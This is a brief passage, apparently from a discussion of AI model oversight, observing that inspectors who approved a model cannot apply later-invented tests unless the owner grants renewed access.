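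Both arrangements also have to allow for tests that don't exist yet. An inspector who approved a model in January can't apply a test invented in June unless the owner has agreed to give them access again.
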